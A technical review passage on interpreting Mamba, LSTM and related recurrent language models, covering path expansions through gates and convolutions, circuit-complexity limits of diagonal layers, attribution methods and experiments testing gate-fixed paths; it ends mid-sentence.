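*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the convolution also biases what Mamba learns. In the paper's first task, the model sees a number followed by two special tokens. There are four such tokens, each standing for a function, and the model must apply both functions to the number. The pair "34" is an exception to this rule, and "43" never appears in training. A model could answer "43" by composing the two functions or by treating it like "34". Mamba was strongly biased toward composing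 them.

The model produced its answers almost without using its recurrence. When Chen and colleagues set the recurrent weights from the number and the two special tokens to zero, the answers hardly changed. When they instead replaced the convolution's outputs at later tokens with those from a text with the number "43", the model gave the answer for "43" on nearly every pair. Stacked convolutions had carried the information, which is possible because two layers with filters of length four reach six tokens back. A path expansion of Mamba therefore needs to include paths that cross tokens through the convolution alone, with no decay or match.

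In a variant where reversed pairs always had the same answer, Mamba got "34" right every time but failed on "43". The filter gives each offset its own weight, so the two orders produce different vectors. When all the filter weights were set to 1 in the original task, the two orders produced the same vector, and Mamba tended to treat "43" like "34".

The second task requires matching a sequence of three numbers with its reversal among five candidates. Mamba reached 100% accuracy in training but did no better than chance on new examples, whereas a transformer solved the task. Mamba also solved it once Chen and colleagues passed the input from before the convolution to the recurrence and added position embeddings. They attribute the failure to the convolution, but they made both changes together, so it's unclear how much each helped.

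Matching a reversed triple requires the terms for offsets $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ in the match formula to be large and the others small. A layer could do this, at least without its SiLUs, by dividing its state entries into three groups with different read and write filters, so the difficulty seems to lie in training. These models were small and were trained only on synthetic data, so the bias may be weaker in large language models.

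### Induction in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 drops the short convolution. Lahoti and colleagues describe its three-term recurrence as an implicit convolution of width two, but this convolution acts on the product $B_tu_t$, so the write vector $B_t$ and the content $u_t$ shift together. "Potter" is therefore written twice under its own key and never under "Harry", which means the one-layer mechanism is no longer available in this form.

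Retrieval has not worsened, though. On one test of finding a planted fact in 2,048 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 scored 95.4 and Mamba-2 scored 53.8. The models differ in many ways, but Mamba-3 must have some other way to associate neighbouring tokens.

One possibility is a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the constants they add to the read and write vectors make the layer behave partly like a convolution. Combined with the rotations, these constants can indeed select an offset. Suppose that every token rotates a pair of state entries by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 0.3 of its size, and that the constant read vector is 90 degrees ahead of the constant write vector. With equal write strengths and no second write, the weights at offsets 0 to 4 are proportional to

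$$0,\quad 0.3,\quad 0,\quad -0.027,\quad 0 .$$

This head reads almost only the previous token, whatever the tokens are. A later layer could then use the head's output in the write vector, and this would be K-composition, as in a transformer. If Mamba-3 works this way, its write-vector scores between layers should be higher than Mamba-2's.

### Which routes the experiments isolate

Mamba's two-layer induction on treecall almost certainly involves the write vector, because the second layer has to match something that the first layer put at the value's position. But Arora and colleagues restored the whole stream at that position, which also restored the content, the step size and the output gate, so their experiment doesn't isolate the write vector. The name-swapping experiment in mamba-370m has the same limitation, because it changed the input to the recurrence, from which Mamba-1 computes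 $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size.

There are no known measurements of composition between specific layers for the read vector, the step size or the output gate. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plotted how layer 39's step sizes add and remove information, but didn't find the plots very informative.

A more selective intervention could separate the routes. After a normal run, one would subtract the first layer's output from the second layer's input, recompute only $B_t$, and keep the recorded values of everything else. Repeating this for each of the other four inputs would show how much the answer depends on each route, and intervening on all five at once would show how they interact. The two-layer Mamba without a convolution would be an easy model to start with, since its two-layer mechanism is already known.

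## Recurrences that are nonlinear in their own state

Mamba, RWKV-7 and the mLSTM compute their gates from the layer's input. The LSTM, the GRU and xLSTM's sLSTM also feed the layer's previous output back into its gates and content. On a recorded text, their state is still an exact weighted sum with one term per token. But each term also depends on all the earlier tokens, so the sum no longer shows what each token contributed.

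### The LSTM cell as a weighted sum

An LSTM keeps a cell state $c_t$ and produces an output $y_t$. At each token it computes a candidate $\tilde c_t$, which is the new content, and three gates with entries between 0 and 1. Without biases, the equations are

$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + R_c y_{t-1}), \qquad i_t,\, f_t,\, o_t = \sigma(W x_t + R\, y_{t-1}) \ \text{ with separate weights for each},$$

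$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot\tilde c_t, \qquad y_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The matrices $R$ carry the feedback. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unroll the cell just as one unrolls a diagonal gated layer:

$$c_t = \sum_{j\le t}\Big(i_j\odot\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\odot\tilde c_j .$$

Each weight is a write strength multiplied by a retention factor. It doesn't depend on how well the current token matches an earlier one, because the output gate scales a whole cell entry regardless of which tokens contributed to it.

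The GRU updates its state as $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot\tilde h_t$, using one gate $z_t$ for both writing and forgetting. Each entry of $h_t$ is therefore a weighted average of the same entry in the initial state and in the candidates up to step $t$.

The sLSTM also computes an average. It has an exponential input gate and divides the cell by a normaliser, as *Unlocking the Power of LSTM for Long Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes. The normaliser adds up the same weights as the cell. If $\tilde\imath_j$ is the input gate before its exponential, token $j$ therefore has a share proportional to

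$$\exp\Big(\tilde\imath_j + \sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\log f_k\Big).$$

Each cell entry thus takes a softmax over the past, with scores that don't depend on the token at which the entry is read. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) let the feedback mix cells within a head but not across heads, so each head's history stays separate within a layer. They left feedback out of the mLSTM so that it could process all tokens in parallel.

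To see what goes wrong with the weighted sum, take a cell with one entry. Hold its input and output gates at 1 and its forget gate at 0.5, and let the candidate be $\tanh(x_t + 2y_{t-1})$. The inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The cell state is then 0.762, 1.238 and 1.553 at the three tokens, and the last value is the sum

$$0.190 + 0.429 + 0.934 = 1.553 .$$

If the first input were zero, the cell would stay at zero throughout, so everything in it comes from token 1. Yet the sum attributes only 12% to token 1. The second and third candidates also derive from token 1, through the layer's recurrent feedback. The gates are constant in this example, but in a real LSTM they also depend on earlier tokens through this feedback.

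In a general recurrent network, as Foerster and colleagues note, the contribution of a stretch of text depends on the state at its start. The Input Switched Affine Network avoids this dependence because it is linear in its state.

### Removing the feedback

Levy and colleagues suspected that an LSTM's performance comes mostly from the weighted sum and little from the feedback. They tested this by removing parts of the model and retraining it. The table gives perplexity for two model sizes on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, and BLEU scores, where higher is better, for English-to-German translation.

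| Model | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, large | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 |
| Candidate is a linear function of the input | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 |
| The same, without the output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.36 |
| Linear candidate, and gates without feedback | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 |
| Feedback but no gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 |

The model in the fourth row is a diagonal gated layer like those of the earlier sections, with a nonlinear function only after the cell. In its first layer, an analyst could look up every gate in a table over the vocabulary. The model matched the LSTM at medium size and did about four points worse at large size. On these tasks, feedback into the gates helped modestly, while feedback into the candidate had no clear benefit.

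Levy and colleagues conclude that the gates provide most of an LSTM's modelling power. This is encouraging for interpretability when choosing an architecture, but it doesn't help much with a trained LSTM, which may use its feedback even if another model could have worked without it.

### How deeply the gates nest

A gate in Mamba also depends on earlier tokens, from the second layer on. The difference lies in how many gates sit inside one another. Compare what a gate at token 500 depends on in two models, reading each arrow as "is computed from":

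- **Mamba-2, two layers:** gate in layer 2 at token 500 ← output of layer 1 at token 500 ← gates in layer 1 at tokens 1 to 500 ← embeddings.
- **sLSTM, one layer:** gate at token 500 ← output at token 499 ← gates at token 499 ← output at token 498 ← … ← gates at token 1 ← embedding.

In the Mamba model, hundreds of first-layer gates are multiplied together, but none is an input to another. If we ignore normalisation, the gates in a 48-layer Mamba-2 are therefore nested at most 48 deep, however long the text. (Mamba-1 can reach two levels per layer, because its step size is computed from content that the SiLU's sigmoid has already scaled.) In the sLSTM, the nesting gets deeper with every token. An xLSTM with 48 blocks, only six of them sLSTM, can have a chain of 1,047 nested gates on a 1,000-token text.

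Nesting makes polynomial expansion far worse. With one state entry and a transition $a+bx_t$, the state after $t$ tokens is a polynomial of degree $t$. Let the transition read the state instead:

$$h_t = (a + b\,h_{t-1})\,h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

Now each step doubles the degree. After ten tokens it is 512 instead of 10, and this is with gates that have no sigmoid.

The table of first-layer gates also becomes incomplete. A forget gate applies a sigmoid to $W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1}$. The first term has one value per vocabulary token, which an analyst can list from the weights. The second term depends on $y_{t-1}$, a continuous vector that varies with all the preceding text. The list would show which tokens push a gate open or shut, but not whether the gate ends up open.

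### What diagonal layers give up

Feedback also lets a recurrence solve problems that diagonal layers probably can't. The evidence comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the Boolean circuits that solve them. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve, where fixed depth means that the number of parallel steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which test whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.

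*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba are in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, as transformers are. The proof starts from the unrolled sum over tokens. Threshold circuits can compute the gates at each token and add up the terms in constant depth, so the only possible obstacle is the product of transitions. When the transitions are diagonal, that product reduces to separate products of scalars, which threshold circuits can also compute in constant depth. This reduction puts the layer in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and it also makes the retention easy to read.

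The result assumes numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends it to precision that grows polynomially, and to a stricter condition on how the circuits are constructed.

Tracking five objects through a series of permutations is complete for a larger class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no Mamba with a fixed number of layers can track such permutations at every length. A one-layer recurrence that applies a sign function to its state at every step can track them, because it can imitate any finite-state machine. Applying a nonlinear function to the layer's output, as Mamba does, doesn't add this ability, because the function is not part of the recurrence.

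*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) notes that this argument depends on the conjecture and leaves open which problems inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ diagonal layers can solve. Experiments suggest that diagonal layers struggle with some of these problems too. Merrill and colleagues (2024) trained models to compute products in three groups of 60 elements each and looked for the fewest layers that exceeded 90% accuracy. One recurrent layer with feedback was enough for every group and sequence length. In the two groups where the order of the elements matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, even though products in one of these groups can be computed in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

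Delta-rule layers can track permutations while remaining linear in their state, so permutation tracking doesn't require feedback. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a path-following problem to examine what feedback adds beyond any linear recurrence. The input lists a start node, a series of directed edges sorted by their first node, and a target. Each node has at most one outgoing edge. A recurrence with feedback remembers the node it has reached and, whenever an edge starts there, moves to the edge's end. Starting at node 1 with edges (1,3), (2,4) and (3,5), it moves to 3, ignores (2,4) and then moves to 5.

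Whether an edge matters depends on the current state. If the number of nodes is fixed, a linear layer could handle this with one state entry per node and one matrix per edge. If the graph grows with the text, a fixed-size state has to store the node's number instead, and the layer has to compare that number with each new edge. Merrill and colleagues prove that a one-layer recurrence with feedback can do this, and that linear recurrences can't unless a long-standing conjecture about circuits is false.

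The models were trained on graphs of up to 100 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 300. All of them did well at the training sizes. On larger graphs, only the nonlinear network stayed near-perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the transformer got much worse. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear network on multiplying long series of 3 × 3 matrices, where feedback should in theory give no advantage.

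A parallel machine can run a linear recurrence in a number of steps close to the logarithm of the sequence length, or about 16 for 64,000 tokens. A nonlinear recurrence with logarithmic precision probably needs about the square of that number, or 256. With polynomial precision, some nonlinear recurrences probably can't be usefully parallelised. These theorems concern what a recurrence can compute with suitable weights. A trained LSTM may use far less than this capacity, but an analyst can't assume so in advance.

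### Linearising around fixed points

Since exact expansion fails, researchers have tried several linear substitutes. The oldest comes from the study of dynamical systems, and Foerster and colleagues cite its use by Sussillo and Barak (2013) on networks trained for simple but varied tasks. One holds the input constant and searches for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged or nearly so. Close to a fixed point $h^*$ with input $x^*$, the network behaves like a time-invariant layer:

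$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*) + K\,(x_t - x^*),$$

where the Jacobians $J$ and $K$ hold the derivatives of the update with respect to the state and the input. The eigenvalues of $J$ then show what the network remembers near that point and for how long.

For example, the recurrence $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1}+x_t)$ with zero input has fixed points at 0 and at about $\pm0.957$. At the outer two, the Jacobian $J$ is about 0.17, so the state quickly recovers from a small disturbance. At 0, $J=2$, so a small disturbance grows. The network can therefore store one bit as the sign of its state.

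Linear models around fixed points don't explain how the stored bit changes. If the state is at $0.957$ and receives an input of $-2.5$, the linear model predicts a dip to $0.75$ and a return to $0.957$, but the state actually jumps to $-0.53$ and, with no further input, settles at $-0.957$. The method is accurate while the network holds information but fails when the network updates that information. The problem is worse for text because every token is a new and often large input, so the state may never come near a fixed point.

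Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) address the switching by linearising around many points. They train a second network alongside the recurrent one to supply the point for each step, and training pushes these points towards fixed points. For the one-bit network, such a model could use one linear map at each stable point and a rule for moving between them. The result resembles an Input Switched Affine Network, except that the state helps to choose the map. The dependence on history that made the original network hard to expand therefore remains in the choice of map. The method also needs extra training, so an analyst is partly studying a new model.

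### Dividing up the output

Other methods do not change the network and instead divide its output among the tokens of one text. Foerster and colleagues describe a method by Murdoch and Szlam (2017) that uses telescoping sums. In its simplest form, the method credits each token with the change in the cell at that token, so the credits add up to the final value. Many other ways of dividing the output are also exact, and Murdoch and Szlam justified theirs by showing that decision rules built from it worked well.

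Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, follows a chosen word or phrase through the LSTM. It splits every quantity into a part $\beta$ from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. Linear maps keep the parts separate. At a tanh, the method averages over the two orders in which one could add the parts, so the phrase receives

$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta) + \tanh(\beta+\gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big].$$

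When a gate multiplies content, the products that mix the two parts need another rule. Murdoch, Liu and Yu applied the method to sentiment classifiers, where a phrase such as "not good" has an effect that neither word has alone.

Unlike the weighted sum, contextual decomposition follows the echoes in the three-token example and credits everything to token 1. The shares it assigns add up correctly, but they don't predict the effect of deleting one of two redundant tokens. If two tokens each contribute 2 to the argument of a tanh, the output is 0.999 and each token receives half. Deleting one lowers the output by only 0.035, because the other nearly saturates the tanh by itself. The method also needs a separate run for each phrase, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million phrases.

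### Products of Jacobians

Differentiating the recurrence gives another expansion. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the state at token $k$ with respect to the previous state, and $K_s$ that of the state at token $s$ with respect to its input. A small change in $x_s$ then changes the state at token $t$ by

$$J_tJ_{t-1}\cdots J_{s+1}K_s\,\delta x_s .$$

The product of Jacobians has the same form as a path in a gated linear layer, with the Jacobians as transitions. Each Jacobian includes the effect of the state on the gates, so the product covers gate paths to first order. Paths computed with recorded gates omit this effect.

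Newton-type methods for running nonlinear recurrences in parallel, such as DEER and ParaRNN, use the same matrices. They start from a guess at all the states, linearise the update around each guess, and solve

$$h_t^{\text{new}} = f(h_{t-1}^{\text{old}},x_t) + J_t\,(h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - h_{t-1}^{\text{old}})$$

for all tokens at once, since this is a linear recurrence. Then they repeat with the new states. At each round at least one more state from the start of the text becomes exact, and usually far more do. Merrill and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that, for predictable systems, the total time grows with the square of the logarithm of the length, as their theory leads one to expect.

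Once the iteration has converged, the linear recurrence reproduces the network's states exactly. Its transitions are $J_t$, and the content written at token $t$ is the remainder $b_t = h_t - J_th_{t-1}$. Running the model therefore also gives an analyst an exact sum over tokens. But $b_t$ depends on the previous state, so this sum has the same fault as the one from Levy and colleagues.

The table applies all these divisions to the three-token LSTM cell, whose inputs were 1, 0 and 0.

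| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of candidates | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.934 | 1.553 |
| Newton's linear recurrence | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.844 | 1.553 |
| Changes in the cell | 0.762 | 0.477 | 0.315 | 1.553 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.553 | 0 | 0 | 1.553 |
| Jacobian product times input | 0.195 | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Drop in the final cell if the input is set to zero | 1.553 | 0 | 0 | – |

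The Jacobians correctly assign zero to tokens 2 and 3, but they account for only an eighth of the cell's value, because the tanh functions are close to saturation and small changes to the first input hardly change it. The attributions from four of the five methods sum exactly to the cell's value but disagree about every token, so an exact sum is weak evidence that an explanation of a nonlinear recurrence is right.

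### A recurrent network that plans

The best case against pessimism is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly reverse-engineers this network, a convolutional LSTM trained by reinforcement learning. Its three layers each run three times before every move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, with one number per grid square in each. The gates depend on the previous state through 3 × 3 convolutions, so the recurrence is nonlinear in its own state. Earlier work found that the network solves 4.7% more levels if it first processes the opening position ten times, which suggests that it uses its recurrence to plan.

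Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent a direction. When a "right" channel is active on a square, a box or the player will later move right from there. They call the 59 channels that hold such plans "path channels". To test the labels, they cleared the state a channel carried over from earlier steps while letting it recompute its value from the present observation. Doing this to the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels cleared.

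They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move. Editing both the box and player channels succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly above the 82.5% for linear probes, classifiers trained to read plans from the activations. Editing only the player channels succeeded just 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

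Taufeeque and colleagues then used the weights to explain how the plan forms. The network's encoder has no nonlinear function, so they could multiply its convolutions into the weights that read from it and get a single kernel from the image to each gate. This is path expansion in the original sense, applied to the only part of the network where it is exact. The resulting kernels start short path segments next to boxes, targets and the player. Kernels in the recurrent weights extend an active path by a square or so at each step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same recurrent kernels carry back along a path until it disappears. Where two paths compete for a box, the direction channels suppress one another until the stronger one wins.

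An intervention on the weights supports this account. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The main findings held in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a state whose entries have a meaning, then read the weights for a single step, which are the same at every step. They described how a plan changes from one step to the next, so the depth of nesting doesn't matter and they didn't unroll the recurrence into paths from early inputs to late outputs. This worked partly because the state is laid out like the board and a channel means the same thing on every square. A language model's state has no such layout. The account is also incomplete. They could not label 21 of the channels, and their main pictures of the extension kernels average over the LSTM's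 gates, which hides what each gate does.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows that even tiny networks are hard to explain completely. One family of recurrent networks takes a series of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. Their update is $h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + w x_t)$. As with gates, recording which neurons are active on an input makes the network exactly linear on that input, but the number of activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of steps.

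ARC holds that an explanation of a network should let us estimate its accuracy from its weights at least as well as testing it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC checked every linear region and predicted the error rate of about 1 in 13,000. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and believes that it more or less understands the network.

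The next network has 16 neurons, 432 parameters and ten numbers to read, and its accuracy is 95.3%. ARC could explain five neurons. Two of them, $p$ and $q$, approximately follow

$$p_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(p_t+q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(x_t - p_t - q_t).$$

If $p_t+q_t$ is the largest number so far (or zero, if none was positive), then $p_{t+1}$ stores that maximum and $q_{t+1}$ is the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is the new maximum. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair goes from $(0,3)$ to $(3,0)$ to $(3,2)$. By induction, the argument holds at every step, so it covers all the linear regions at once, just as the single-step description of the Sokoban network covers all plan lengths. The other three neurons compute related quantities, such as the maximum with one recent number left out.

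Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC found no such description for them. The approximation errors also grow for more complicated neurons. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that had 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. When the post appeared, ARC had no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that could compete with random testing, and said that finding one for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

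## Tests of gate-fixed paths on trained models

A Mamba layer with its gates fixed reproduces its output on the recorded text by construction, so this agreement is not evidence that the paths explain the model. To test whether they do, researchers have to change something and compare the result with the prediction from the paths. They have done this extensively for transformers with frozen attention patterns, but only partially for Mamba.

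### Frozen attention in large transformers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at one output on one prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. Each transcoder unit, called a feature, then has an input that is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In this report's terms, the graph contains value paths but no gate paths through attention.

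To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the model and measured how later features changed. The influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and its frozen replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the changes could be badly wrong even when their directions were still correlated, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause. Errors could build up faster in a Mamba model, which has many more quantities to freeze in every layer.

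Frozen attention also leaves some behaviour unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

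*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of the gap by writing the stream at each position as a sum of features, which turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where a selected 3–10% of heads computed their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The suppression did not change what the heads could carry from "Sally", so it intervened on a gate path.

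Another of their examples is a more serious problem for an analysis based on value paths. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, attention carried much the same features from the "banana" token, but through different heads, because some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads. An analyst who froze the attention patterns would see similar information leading to opposite answers.

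Their method explains attention scores, but it doesn't directly explain how the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also looks for the causes of attention, but uses a single forward pass and no replacement model.

The same idea would work for an mLSTM without a convolution, whose match is also a sum over pairs of features. Forgetting would be simpler in one respect, because the input to each forget gate's sigmoid is linear in the stream and so is a sum over single features. But each head has one such sum for every token between the source and the reader, so an analyst would have 500 sums per head for a source 500 tokens back. There appears to be no published attempt at this.

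### A hunger feature in a small Mamba

The closest thing to an attribution graph for Mamba comes from a blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (Ruggeri, 2026). Ruggeri trained a four-layer Mamba on TinyStories, then a transcoder for each block. Each transcoder imitates the whole block, including the part that moves information between tokens.

The model predicts words such as "excited" after "I'm so", but predicts "hungry" after "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so". In the longer prompt, feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes strongly active on the last token. Turning this feature on in the short prompt changed the top prediction to "hungry", and turning it on after "Once Upon a Time" produced stories about food. Ruggeri unrolled the recurrence of layer 0 with recorded gates to find the feature's source. The main path starts at "eat" and runs through channel 920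 to the feature at the last token.

The interventions test only the last step of this circuit, from the feature to the output, though Ruggeri calls the circuit causally verified. To test the first step, one could remove what channel 920 carries from "eat" and check whether the feature becomes less active. The path also doesn't explain why the channel still holds "eat" after a full stop and several other words, which depends on the decays in between.

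The formulas in the post have several faults, one of which Ruggeri openly calls a brute approximation. To trace a path back through the convolution, the method divides each channel's value after the convolution by its value before it and treats this ratio as a simple scaling at that token. Suppose a filter puts weight 0.2 on the present token and 0.8 on the previous one, and the channel's values are 5 at "eat" and 0.1 at "toasts". After the convolution, the value at "toasts" is

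$$0.2\cdot 0.1 + 0.8\cdot 5 = 4.02 .$$

The ratio is 40.2, so the method attributes all 4.02 to "toasts", although 4.00 of it came from "eat". If the value at "toasts" were $-0.1$, the ratio would be $-39.8$. If the value were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

None of this is necessary, because the convolution is linear. With filters of length four, each token enters the recurrence at up to four positions. An analyst can trace each of these entries separately, using its own filter weight, recorded sigmoid value and decays.

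For the output gate, the ratio is the gate's value, so fixing the gate is exact. However, the gate acts when the layer reads its state, but the post's formula uses the gate's value at the source token instead of the reading token. The formulas also omit the block's input and output projections.

The decay product has a smaller error, which is that it starts at the source token instead of one token later as in the unrolled recurrence. With $a=-1$, the extra factor makes the path's weight about 10% too small at a step size of 0.1 and 95% too small at a step size of 3, so the error is worst for the tokens that the layer writes most strongly. These errors may not change the hunger example, where "eat" is a plausible source, but they would matter in a systematic search for circuits. The post studies one feature in one small model and gives no figure for how accurately the transcoders reproduce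 the blocks.

### Dividing an output among tokens

Pitorro and Treviso do expand the convolution offset by offset, although they approximate the SiLU after it. Their method, LaTIM, computes the vector that each earlier token contributes to a layer's output and uses the vector's length as that token's score. They first tested it on models with 13 million parameters trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. For each copied token, the scores should be highest for the original token and its immediate neighbours. On Mamba-2, LaTIM reached an area under the curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.79 for the implicit attention matrices of Ali and colleagues. On Mamba-1, the figures were 0.88 and 0.84.

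On a German–English translation set with reference word alignments, LaTIM's scores for a small Mamba-1 had an error rate of 0.46 at the best layer, compared with 0.84 for the implicit attention matrices. Combining contributions from all layers raised LaTIM's error rate to 0.68, compared with 0.50 for MambaLRP, the relevance method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. This result is discouraging because a path expansion needs to work across layers, although the problem may lie in the combination rule rather than the paths.

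Retraining Mamba-2 without the SiLU, which makes LaTIM's sum exact, lowered the alignment error only from 0.47 to 0.46, so exactness mattered little for predicting alignments. But alignments show which source word a translator would connect with a target word, and a model might use other information. Pitorro and Treviso didn't test whether removing a high-scoring token changes the output more than removing a low-scoring one.

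LaTIM also gives a token no credit for setting gates. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, do give such credit, in an image classifier called VMamba. They explain the difference between the model's output on an image and on a reference image. When a product $ab$ changes because both factors change, they divide the difference as follows:

$$\Delta(ab) = \big(b^0\Delta a + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b\big) + \big(a^0\Delta b + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b\big),$$

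where $a^0$ and $b^0$ are the values on the reference. Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the interaction. If $a$ is a gate and $b$ is content, the two brackets are their shares.

They then replaced pixels in order of importance and measured the effect on the output. Their method, which counts gates, ranked pixels better than MambaLRP, which holds the selection parameters constant, when the replacement was the image's mean colour. The two methods did about equally well when the replacement was blurred pixels. Kakati and Puhan warn that even shares that add up exactly don't predict the effect of changing only the gates or only the content.

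### Heads that respond strongly at their gates

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether the important heads in pretrained Mamba models can be found by picking those whose gates react most. It studies the state sink, the tendency of some heads to take unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker.

In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they selected 254 heads, about 5% of the total, whose step sizes responded to the opening marker and to no other kind of token they checked. They compared this set, A, with an equally large set, B, chosen for high activation. The sets shared only 13 heads. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, from silencing each set, minus the increase from silencing the same number of random heads.

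| Model and predictions | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens of a text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens of a text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B mattered at least as much as set A in every row. The shared heads don't account for this, because at least one set still had a clear effect without them. Someone who found either set first could have called it the circuit for boundary tokens.

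The heads in set A are important, but their step sizes seem to matter much less than their outputs. Silencing these heads reduced the number of trials in which the model retrieved a planted fact from 1,024 tokens from 30 out of 30 to zero, while silencing a random set of the same size left all 30 successful. When Jiang and Zhang removed the input-dependent part of the step sizes, or replaced the step sizes with a median value, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

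This result mildly supports fixing the gates, because it suggests that these heads could run with constant step sizes on every text. However, the experiment changed only one kind of gate in a small share of heads, and the read and write vectors could still respond to the text. In Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, by contrast, using median step sizes in the selected channels raised the loss on newlines by 3.03 nats, while silencing the same channels raised it by 0.62.

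The effects of silencing different sets weren't additive either. In the larger Mamba-2, silencing set A together with the heads that respond to two kinds of token raised the loss on newlines by 9.36 nats, while the separate increases sum to 6.63. On the first eight tokens of a text, the joint increase was smaller than the sum. Each of these comparisons used 30 documents. Jiang and Zhang added the comparison of step sizes with outputs after planning the study.

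Selecting parts of a model by their response to gates can also fail to narrow the search, because too many parts respond. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* selects parts of a 130-million-parameter Mamba by their sensitivity to step sizes and by the damage from removing them, and keeps 668 of 768 candidates.

### Crossing values and gates

None of these studies measures how much of a language model's response to a changed text passes through value paths. One could measure it by running altered tokens with the original gates, as in the three-token example earlier. Adding the reverse run, with the original tokens and the altered gates, also isolates the interaction. The full test has five steps:

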